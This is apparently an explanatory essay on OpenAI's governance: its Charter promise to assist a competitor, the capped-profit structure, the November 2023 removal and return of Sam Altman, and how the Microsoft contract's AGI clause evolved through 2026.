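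OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise, but the promise has weak legal force. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its for-profit arm with a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, required the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. A Delaware official called this one of the key concessions they obtained, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign for public-interest control of OpenAI. The campaign points out that the promise is not in the new company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

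In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles without the promise. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Not For Private Gain (2026) confirmed that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website that September with the promise intact, and asked the company to state whether it stood by the promise. The attorneys general would have grounds to object if OpenAI took the Charter down, but they would find it much harder to make OpenAI help a particular competitor, because OpenAI left the terms of that help to a future agreement.

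The trigger may no longer be remote. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of that year. If he is right, a competitor only slightly behind OpenAI could have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI would have to decide whether the words "before we do" excuse it from helping.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI still needed investors after Musk left. In March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a partnership controlled by the nonprofit that could raise private money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could earn only a limited return. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any return above that would go to the nonprofit.

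The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. The documents opened with this warning in a large purple box. Under the operating agreement quoted in Not For Private Gain, the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles takes precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". The operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, another company in the group, advised investors to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

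Two rules limited conflicts of interest on OpenAI's board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at once, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for instance on payouts. The board then had eight members, so at most three could hold stakes and at least five could vote on such questions. Three of the eight, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. The charitable foundation of another director, Reid Hoffman, was among the investors, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether that counted as his stake.

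OpenAI did not announce a casting vote, although an eight-member board can split 4–4. It also did not name anyone to decide whether a question involved a conflict. Ben & Jerry's had a similar problem when its owner and its independent directors disagreed about which decisions belonged to the social mission.

Weiss describes the nonprofit's control under this structure as undisputed, and the board would have won almost any legal dispute with investors. But the announcement didn't say what would happen if funders or staff refused to go along with the board. If the board had delayed a model for a year because it seemed unsafe, investors could have refused to fund the next round, and half of the roughly 100 employees could have taken jobs elsewhere. The board's decision would still have stood, but it might no longer have had a laboratory capable of carrying out the mission.

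A required waiting period, a mediator or an independent safety review could have given both sides time to settle before anyone left. The argument against such steps is that they would give investors a formal way to pressure a board that was supposed to be free to ignore them. That objection is weaker because investors already had a great deal of leverage. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, and its agreement with Microsoft later that year also made the board's control of AGI a commercial question.

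### The departure of Anthropic's founders

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left around the end of 2020 with several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Amodei has criticized OpenAI's approach to safety. None of Anthropic's founders had been on the board that OpenAI listed in 2019, so they could not outvote the people they disagreed with. Investors and employees had promised to put the mission ahead of profit, but those agreements did not give researchers a way to challenge the board's or the managers' interpretation of the mission.

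Leaving let the senior researchers put their own views into practice without settling who had been right. Altman and the board kept control of OpenAI, and the researchers went to a new company where they could write the rules on control from the start. OpenAI carried on without them, which bears out part of what Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk in 2017. But the group became a competitor, which gave their exit more lasting influence than a resignation alone would have had.

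Ending a dispute this way can harm the public, whereas two restaurant partners who separate and open rival restaurants harm mainly each other and may benefit their customers. The Charter had warned that competition between developers could leave too little time for safety, and the split added another developer. But the split may also have made the industry safer, if Anthropic's methods were better or pushed others to improve. Because Anthropic's founders shared much of OpenAI's original concern about safety, their company became a natural candidate for the help that OpenAI promised in the Charter. To give that help, OpenAI's leaders would have to entrust AGI to people who had left because they did not trust OpenAI's approach.

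## The OpenAI board crisis, November 2023

Anthropic's founders may have tried to change OpenAI's leadership before they left. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quotes a report that a senior scientist and other researchers asked the board to push out Sam Altman, the chief executive, and left after they failed. The board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

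### The votes needed to dismiss Altman

The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre.

The nonprofit's bylaws of January 2016, which appear in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), let the board remove any officer "with or without cause". The board could do this by majority vote at a meeting, after giving every director 48 hours' notice by phone or email, or without a meeting if every director consented in writing. Altman was a director, so he would have learned of the plan to remove him either way.

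Another clause allowed a way around this. The directors were also the nonprofit's "members", who elect and remove directors much as shareholders do in a company. A majority of members could act in writing without notice, so four of the six could remove Altman and Brockman from the board. As the only directors left, they could then dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent.

The events are consistent with that route. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on November 16 Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley all signed a document ending Altman's employment. But the rules may have changed since 2016. The original bylaws allowed at most seven directors, and OpenAI had eight in 2019. The 2015 certificate of incorporation said that the nonprofit had no members, so unless OpenAI had amended it, Altman might have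 had grounds to challenge his removal from the board.

Calling a meeting and hiding its purpose would have been risky too. In a 2025 dispute at another Delaware company, Altumind, three of five directors removed the other two as officers at a meeting whose notice did not mention the plan. The notice complied with the bylaws, but Vice Chancellor Will ruled against the three, writing that equity "will not abide such duplicity toward fellow directors".

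Nobody outside the board had a vote, including OpenAI's investors and its roughly 770 employees. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI's for-profit arm over five years, could not tell the board what to do (Confino, 2023).

### How the majority formed

The board had shrunk because its members had argued for more than a year about who should replace departed directors and could not agree. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. He testified on October 1, 2025 that he had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

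In October 2023 Altman tried to remove Toner over a research paper that criticized OpenAI's safety practices, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023). Sutskever, who recalled the paper as praising Anthropic, said he had supported her removal at one point. Altman needed four votes, and he, Brockman and Sutskever had three. If he had removed her and her seat had stayed empty, D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever could still have dismissed him 3–2. If an ally had replaced her, the board would have split 3–3 and he would have kept his job.

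At the independent directors' request, Sutskever set out his case in a 52-page memo. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked her account with the other people it named, and said it had not occurred to him to do so. The memo alleged, for example, that Altman had misrepresented a colleague's view on whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a safety review. Sutskever had not asked the colleague and did not know whether the review had taken place. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although he had learned no facts that changed his view.

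The independent directors had their own complaints. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told them a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. In 2024 she said that after years of such episodes the four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024).

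### November 17 to 22

On Friday, November 17, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but it gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman was to step down as board chair but keep his job, and he quit the same day. Three more people left within hours, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

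Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning. He testified in May 2026 that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons and that he considered the affair "amateur city", as reported in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Within 24 hours Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the staff, according to The American Bazaar.

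On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision "was not made in response to malfeasance" or to OpenAI's financial or safety practices. This made the board's silence harder to understand. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

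That weekend the board also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea. He recalled that the other directors were more open to it, Toner most of all, but did not know whether she or Anthropic had approached the other first. He remembered Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei, being excited but raising practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. A merger would have put executives the board trusted more than Altman in charge, but employees who were already angry would have been working for a competitor.

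By Sunday Altman was negotiating his return, but the talks had stalled over the board's role and membership (Fortune, 2023). D'Angelo was looking for a combination of directors that both sides could accept, but Altman and Nadella rejected his proposal. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In them, Murati indicated that she had rehired Altman and that D'Angelo knew. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch.

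On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman, and Nadella offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Employees sent the board a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless he came back and the directors resigned. More than 750 people signed, about 97 percent of the workforce by BNN Bloomberg's (2023) count of 770, or about 94 percent by Good Morning America's count of 800. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

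Shear gave the board little support. He threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the news came out early on Wednesday, November 22.

Under the settlement, D'Angelo stayed on the board and two outsiders joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Altman and Brockman returned as executives without board seats, and the new board agreed to commission an independent review. Altman had wanted a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, but the directors refused to give one. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat.

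Microsoft had more influence over the new board than its observer seat alone gave it. During the crisis, Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to one suggestion, former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene, according to GeekWire.

### Why the board gave way

The directors kept their legal authority throughout the crisis. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors were a majority of the four-member board, and only the directors could elect their successors. Altman acknowledged in court that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed the new board, California Insider reported.

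| Party | Votes on November 20 | What it could do or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | 3 of 4 | Choose the chief executive, elect new directors, refuse to resign |
| Sutskever | 1 of 4 | Public support for the dismissal |
| Staff | None | Their work |
| Microsoft | None | Computing power and money, and it could hire the staff |
| Other investors | None | Money for the share sale and for later funding rounds |

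Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much stronger because they could leave and continue the same work together, with a partner that already supplied OpenAI's computers. Without the offer, 750 people would have had to find new jobs separately, and many might have stayed. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had a position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed.

Microsoft's offer also weakened the directors' best reason to hold out. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, as Sutskever recalled, that this could be consistent with the mission. A director who thought the company was becoming dangerous might reasonably take that view. But if Altman and the staff moved to Microsoft, the research would continue at a company the nonprofit did not control. By giving way, the directors at least kept Altman under a board with a duty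 to the mission.

### The share sale and the exit terms

Employees also had money at stake. Investors were planning to buy some of their shares but could withdraw if Altman did not return. An employee who planned to sell half of a $2 million holding, for example, would lose $1 million in cash if the sale collapsed, even if OpenAI survived. Moving to Microsoft would not have saved the sale, so employees did best if the threat worked and nobody had to leave. Fewer people would therefore have left than signed.

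We can't tell how much this mattered compared with loyalty to Altman or anger at the board. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not worried about losing his equity. At the trial in May 2026, he valued his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

OpenAI's exit terms gave it power over employees who left individually. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that the company asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that it could cancel equity they had already earned if they refused. Altman said OpenAI had never used this power, and the company withdrew the terms that month.

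Under those terms, a researcher with $2 million in vested equity who resigned over safety would have had to choose between keeping the money and being free to explain why they left. But threatening to cancel the shares of 750 people leaving together would have been a weak deterrent, because shares in an AI laboratory with almost no staff would have been worth little anyway. The terms therefore did little to restrain the revolt that defeated the board, but they discouraged individual critics from telling outsiders what was happening inside the company.

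### The law firm's review and the sworn testimony

In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the report. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. Altman then rejoined the board.

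Taylor and Summers got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, so they had a reason to want the matter closed. However, Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. Some of the review's findings also favoured the old board. Taylor said the review had concluded that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

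Evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, supports parts of this account and complicates others. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the board's decision to remove Altman. Toner and McCauley also described a loss of trust, but some of the statements they distrusted were about safety reviews. Both accounts can be true if the directors did not think any particular product was dangerous but doubted that Altman would tell them if one was.

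The board originally said its decision resulted from a "deliberative review process". Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He also said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

Murati's actions are the hardest to reconcile. She supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and in testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) she accused him of saying opposite things to different people. Yet she campaigned for his return and described her own concerns as "completely management related". Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow ..." She testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and had not told her team that her complaints contributed to it.

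Four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, said Altman had lied to or misled them, which he denied. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely says none was needed. But Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he assumed their version of the GPT-4 Turbo episode was true. The jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026. It was deciding his claims about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

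### Whether better procedure would have made the dismissal last

MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, was among the first to argue that the directors really had the power to dismiss Sam Altman but mishandled it. If so, the dismissal should have lasted had they followed some different procedure.

A notice period would probably have had the opposite effect. If the bylaws had given a chief executive two weeks to answer before any removal, Altman could have forced a 3–3 tie by winning back just one of the four directors who opposed him, and Sutskever changed sides within three days. But Altman would also have had a chance to respond to the second-hand claims in the memo, and the directors would have learned how fragile their majority was before they announced anything. Warning Nadella alone might have kept Microsoft calm, or might have given him more time to prepare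 a job offer for Altman.

Several people mediated, but only after the dismissal. Altman later thanked Taylor, Summers, Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky and former congressman Will Hurd for their help. A mediator would have been more useful a year earlier, when the directors were deadlocked over new members. They could have filled several seats at once, with each side proposing one person and an outsider proposing another. A larger board might still have dismissed Altman, but the decision would have been less likely to depend on one person's vote.

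An interim leader who had agreed in advance to serve would have helped the board most. Murati told the directors that she did not want to serve unless they could "legitimize" the decision. They could have asked her beforehand to commit to three months in the job, about as long as WilmerHale's review took, and to explain to employees what she had seen. If she had refused, they would have known they had no successor. Employees might have waited for an investigation under a leader they trusted, but Shear was a stranger to them and apparently had not seen the evidence.

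### Whether the power was ever real

Altman has said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure of its own. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, likewise distinguishes having a legal right to intervene from using it. On this view, no procedure would have kept the dismissal in place as long as the staff could leave together and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

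The events of November 2023 do not quite prove this. When the employees signed their letter, three days had passed and the board had not published any example of what Altman had done wrong. Some would have signed even after reading the memo, but nobody knows how many. An agreed interim leader would have tested the theory, because employees would have had both an explanation and a manager they knew.

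The directors could not run the company without Altman, but they had enough authority to win concessions over the terms of his return. He lost his board seat for more than three months, accepted an investigation and did not get the statement he wanted. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, helped oversee the company afterwards.

To gain that second power, the board would have needed rules that bound Microsoft. For example, Microsoft could have promised not to recruit OpenAI's staff during a dispute and to keep providing computing capacity no matter who was in charge of OpenAI. Microsoft would have had little reason to agree after it had invested, and such a promise would also have restricted employees who wanted to leave for good reasons.

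### Whether the directors defeated their own aim

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI's board to that of Ben & Jerry's. Fried thinks OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. He told Gioino that they thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, and that Altman is "still there." The directors who cared most about safety left, as did leading researchers who shared their concerns. Sutskever resigned in 2024 and founded another AI company. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that OpenAI dissolved two teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI, and that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

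Fried is right about who stayed and who left, but the dismissal may not have caused all of these changes. Campbell had already seen OpenAI shift from research towards commercial products, and Sutskever testified that he left because he had a new idea that suited a new company. The directors might also have lost their influence if they had done nothing. Altman had already tried to remove Toner, and one more director friendly to him could have given him a board that would never dismiss him.

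The settlement is better compared with a bargain the four directors could have made before firing Altman. With their majority, they could have offered to leave him in place in return for an independent investigation and new directors whom both sides accepted. A mediator could have helped the two sides reach such terms, and Toner and McCauley might have kept their seats. The settlement gave the four the investigation and the new directors, but they had to give up their majority to get them. Altman might have refused the bargain, or used the delay to win over Sutskever, the danger that had led them to act in secret.

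### Tallarita on the limits of corporate governance

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, thinks that no arrangement inside a company can control catastrophic risks from AI for long. If an AI system became uncontrollable, he argues, it would be too late for a board to "pull the plug", so governments will eventually have to regulate these risks. Board Agenda summarized his argument in December 2023.

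He draws five lessons from OpenAI. A company serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both its investors and its executives. Even with an inventive structure, it will struggle to resist the profit motive, which produces what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Independence does not give directors a reason to pursue the mission well, so they may need outside scrutiny or incentives tied to the mission. Companies should try to make safety profitable. Their boards also need "cognitive distance", meaning directors who see the risks differently from the people who build the technology.

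Tallarita suggests the old board may have had too little of this distance because it included so many AI experts. Sutskever complained that the directors lacked board experience. The board could have had both problems, but they call for different recruits. The business leaders who joined after the crisis may also have been too close to the company's view of the risks.

The crisis supports Tallarita's point about profit better than his point about catastrophe. Employees and investors had strong financial reasons to want Altman back, but by WilmerHale's account the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous product. If they had been, employees could still have escaped the board's authority by moving to Microsoft, whereas a regulator could have ordered both companies to stop. But a regulator, like the board, depends on what executives tell it, and OpenAI's directors had dismissed Altman because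 they no longer believed him.

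## Who decides that AGI has arrived: Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

The same OpenAI board was also responsible for deciding when the company had built AGI. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a decision that it had would have ended some of Microsoft's most valuable rights. The companies later added a profit test and then a panel of outside experts. In April 2026, before any panel had ruled, they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would end by a fixed date instead.

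### The rights that ended at AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. In return, OpenAI (2019) planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The licence and the companies' other commercial terms did not cover AGI.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. GeekWire reports only that Microsoft would have lost access to future models, which fits the 2019 announcement better. If Microsoft had been selling five OpenAI models when the board found that a sixth was AGI, then on the narrower reading it could have kept selling those five, but most customers would soon have wanted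 the sixth.

Microsoft had other ways to profit. Amy Hood, its finance chief, told colleagues that month that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from selling it computing power. But Microsoft came to rely on OpenAI's research. Satya Nadella testified in May 2026 that the company had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported.

### Why OpenAI's board made the decision

OpenAI left the decision about whether AGI had arrived to its nonprofit board, whose duty was to the mission and not to investors. Microsoft could hardly have judged the question fairly, since it would have lost rights by answering yes. But the board had a conflict of interest too. OpenAI limited directors' personal financial stakes, but the board was still ruling on a contract under which OpenAI itself stood to gain or lose.

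In the early years OpenAI had more reason to delay a finding of AGI than to hurry one, because it needed Microsoft's next investment. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft that "we want to do everything we can to make you all commercially successful". Mira Murati, then a vice-president, testified that Altman had told her in 2022 that OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. Once OpenAI could raise money elsewhere, it had more to gain from escaping Microsoft's rights, and would have had more reason to hurry a finding than to delay one.

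The directors also needed to know what OpenAI had built. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on social media, according to depositions that GeekWire reviewed. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Altman said that the product used existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. Even so, if directors could learn of a public launch this way, they might not have heard promptly about a more important model that OpenAI was using only internally. After Microsoft's executives vetted candidates for the new board in November 2023, the directors also looked less independent of Microsoft, which would be harmed if they decided that AGI had arrived.

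### From a test of ability to a test of profit

The 2019 contract, which is 36 pages long, became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), its definition of AGI closely follows the Charter's test of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". That wording is better suited to a statement of principles than to a contract.

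Suppose office work accounts for 45 percent of working hours and 55 percent of wages. A program that outperforms people at every office job and no physical job would be AGI if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. It is also unclear whether a program outperforms a lawyer if its work is slightly worse but costs a hundredth as much. OpenAI's 2019 announcement described AGI differently, as a system that could master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. A program could meet that description without being able to repair a roof or care for a patient.

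The companies added a financial condition in 2023. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that, under the new agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total (quoted in Willison). The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this condition as an addition to the earlier definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

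Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but the condition concerned the *ability* to generate them. If a system had earned $5 billion in its first year, somebody would still have had to forecast whether it could earn $100 billion in total. That would have depended on prices, competitors and regulation as well as on what the system could do. A fairly ordinary model might have passed this part of the test because it was popular, and a dangerous one might have failed because OpenAI kept it off the market.

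If the AGI test followed what Microsoft was entitled to receive, the profit OpenAI needed to meet it would also have risen each year. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told its board to expect a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. A footnote showed that return rising by 20 percent a year from 2025, as GeekWire reported from Nadella's testimony, which would bring it to about $191 billion after four increases.

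The profit test made an early declaration much harder. When the test became public, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. The original clause let the board end Microsoft's access based only on its judgment of a system's abilities. Under the profit test, Microsoft would keep its access until a system could plausibly repay the investors in full. This protected Microsoft's investment but weakened the idea that the nonprofit would keep AGI out of commercial hands.

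### The bargaining of 2025

By 2025 each company could refuse something the other wanted. OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and new funding depended on doing so by the end of the year. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 shows that Microsoft's first investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure. These decisions needed the consent of partners who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that these rights covered the planned conversion, although Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board.

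OpenAI's board could declare AGI. Even without a threat to do so, the clause affected the negotiations, because any agreement that kept it was worth less to Microsoft. But Microsoft had the stronger position. It could stop the conversion by withholding its consent. If the board had declared AGI, Microsoft would have immediately challenged the declaration under the profit test, since OpenAI was losing money, and OpenAI would probably have lost its new funding while the two sides argued in court.

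On September 11 the companies signed a memorandum of understanding that gave them 45 days to settle the final terms. They closed the deal on October 28, two days after that period ended.

### The expert panel

The new agreement took the final decision away from the board. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, as OpenAI (2025) announced jointly with Microsoft. Several of Microsoft's rights depended on the outcome:

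- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. The companies said they would spread the payments over a longer period, but announced no final date.
- Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI. Its cloud service, Azure, would also remain the only host for the programming interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.
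- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. This category included models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use.

Under the new terms, Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models and products no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived. The right would last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A verified finding that AGI had been reached would have ended Microsoft's revenue share, exclusivity and access to research, but Microsoft could still have sold the AGI, which the original clause would have kept from it.

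A declaration would have helped Microsoft in one respect, by lifting limits on computing power. The agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but the limits applied if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI. The companies said these limits were far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

Only OpenAI could start the process. The panel could reject a premature declaration, but nothing in the announced terms let it act if OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it. This gap mattered little for the payments, since OpenAI gained by declaring as soon as it could, but it would matter more to anyone who hoped the panel would warn the public.

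### How experts can settle a technical dispute

Lawyers call this method expert determination. The parties to a contract agree to have a specialist answer a narrow question of fact, and they usually agree to accept the answer unless the expert acted dishonestly or made an obvious error. The buyer and seller of a company might, for example, ask an accountant what its inventory was worth on the day of the sale. Using an expert is usually quicker and cheaper than arbitration, because the expert can inspect the warehouse and rely on professional knowledge. An arbitrator normally hears evidence and argument from both sides, and may also decide questions of law.

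The method works well for inventory because accountants share rules for valuing it. AI researchers have no such rules for recognizing AGI. The Information noted during the Musk trial in May 2026 that even leading specialists struggle to define it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could largely avoid the problem in that case. She told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and kept detailed evidence about the risks of AGI out of the trial, because Musk's claim concerned a breach of charitable trust. A court ruling on a disputed declaration of AGI would have had to address the definition directly.

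The companies did not announce how they would choose the experts, how many there would be, how sure the experts had to be or how long they could take. Any of these details could have decided the result. If each company had picked one expert and those two had picked a third, the third would probably have had the deciding vote, much as Joseph Danzansky did at Giant Food. If all three had to agree, any one of them could have kept the payments going. If every expert thought there was a 60 percent chance that a system met the definition, the declaration would have succeeded under a "more likely than not" standard but failed under a "clear and convincing evidence" standard.

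The companies also did not publish the definition the panel would apply. If it still included the profit test, the panel would have needed both people who understood AI and people who could forecast a company's earnings.

A more exact question would have made the experts' job easier. The companies could have agreed on 100 tasks, chosen in proportion to the wages people earn from them, and counted a system as AGI if it beat a typical professional on at least 60. An outside body could have kept the tasks secret so that OpenAI could not train a model specifically to pass. The list would still have become outdated as jobs changed, and the companies would have had to argue beforehand over what to include.

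### What changed in April 2026

On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). On April 27, Microsoft announced an amended agreement that removed the link between AGI and the payments (Microsoft, 2026). The payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total.

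| Microsoft's right | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of those rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Exclusive hosting of the programming interface | Until AGI | Ended; OpenAI can use any cloud provider |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
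| Use of confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 percent of its own revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft did not disclose the cap on those payments, but Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) puts it at $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the deal. The Information calculated that OpenAI could have owed as much as $135 billion through 2030 without the cap, so it may save $97 billion.

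Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, concluded that the "until AGI" condition was gone. The announcement's wording leaves little doubt that this is true for the payments. Willison thinks the whole clause no longer applies, but the announcement mentions neither the panel nor the research methods. If the October terms for research still apply, a panel could end Microsoft's access to those methods before the end of 2030, though no payments would depend on its decision.

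### A disputed finding compared with a fixed date

An example shows why both companies might prefer a date. Suppose that from the start of 2026, OpenAI owes Microsoft 20 percent of $100 billion in annual revenue, or $20 billion a year. OpenAI declares AGI on January 1, 2028, and Microsoft disputes it. For simplicity, assume that payments stop after 2030 even if the panel never agrees. The table shows OpenAI's total payments in billions of dollars.

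| Rule | Panel agrees at once | Panel agrees after a year | Panel refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments end when the panel verifies AGI | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Payments end after 2028 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Payments end after 2030 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payments end after 2030, with a cap of 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |

If a panel decides, $60 billion depends on its finding. Raising the chance of a favourable answer by one percentage point is worth $600 million to either company, enough to pay for many lawyers and expert reports. Each month of delay earns Microsoft about $1.7 billion, so it has a reason to ask for more tests. The contract could reduce that incentive by sending payments to a neutral account during the review and refunding them to OpenAI if the panel agrees that AGI has arrived, but the panel would still be under great pressure.

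A fixed date removes the dispute over whether AGI has arrived, but the companies still have to agree on the date. If both think the panel is equally likely to agree at once that AGI has arrived or to refuse, they expect payments to total $70 billion. Ending the payments in mid-2029 gives the same total without the risk. But if OpenAI thinks the chance of agreement is 80 percent and Microsoft thinks it is 20 percent, OpenAI expects to pay $52 billion and Microsoft expects to receive $88 billion, so no single date satisfies both. A date is therefore easier to settle before either side becomes confident about the panel's finding, or when the companies can trade other terms.

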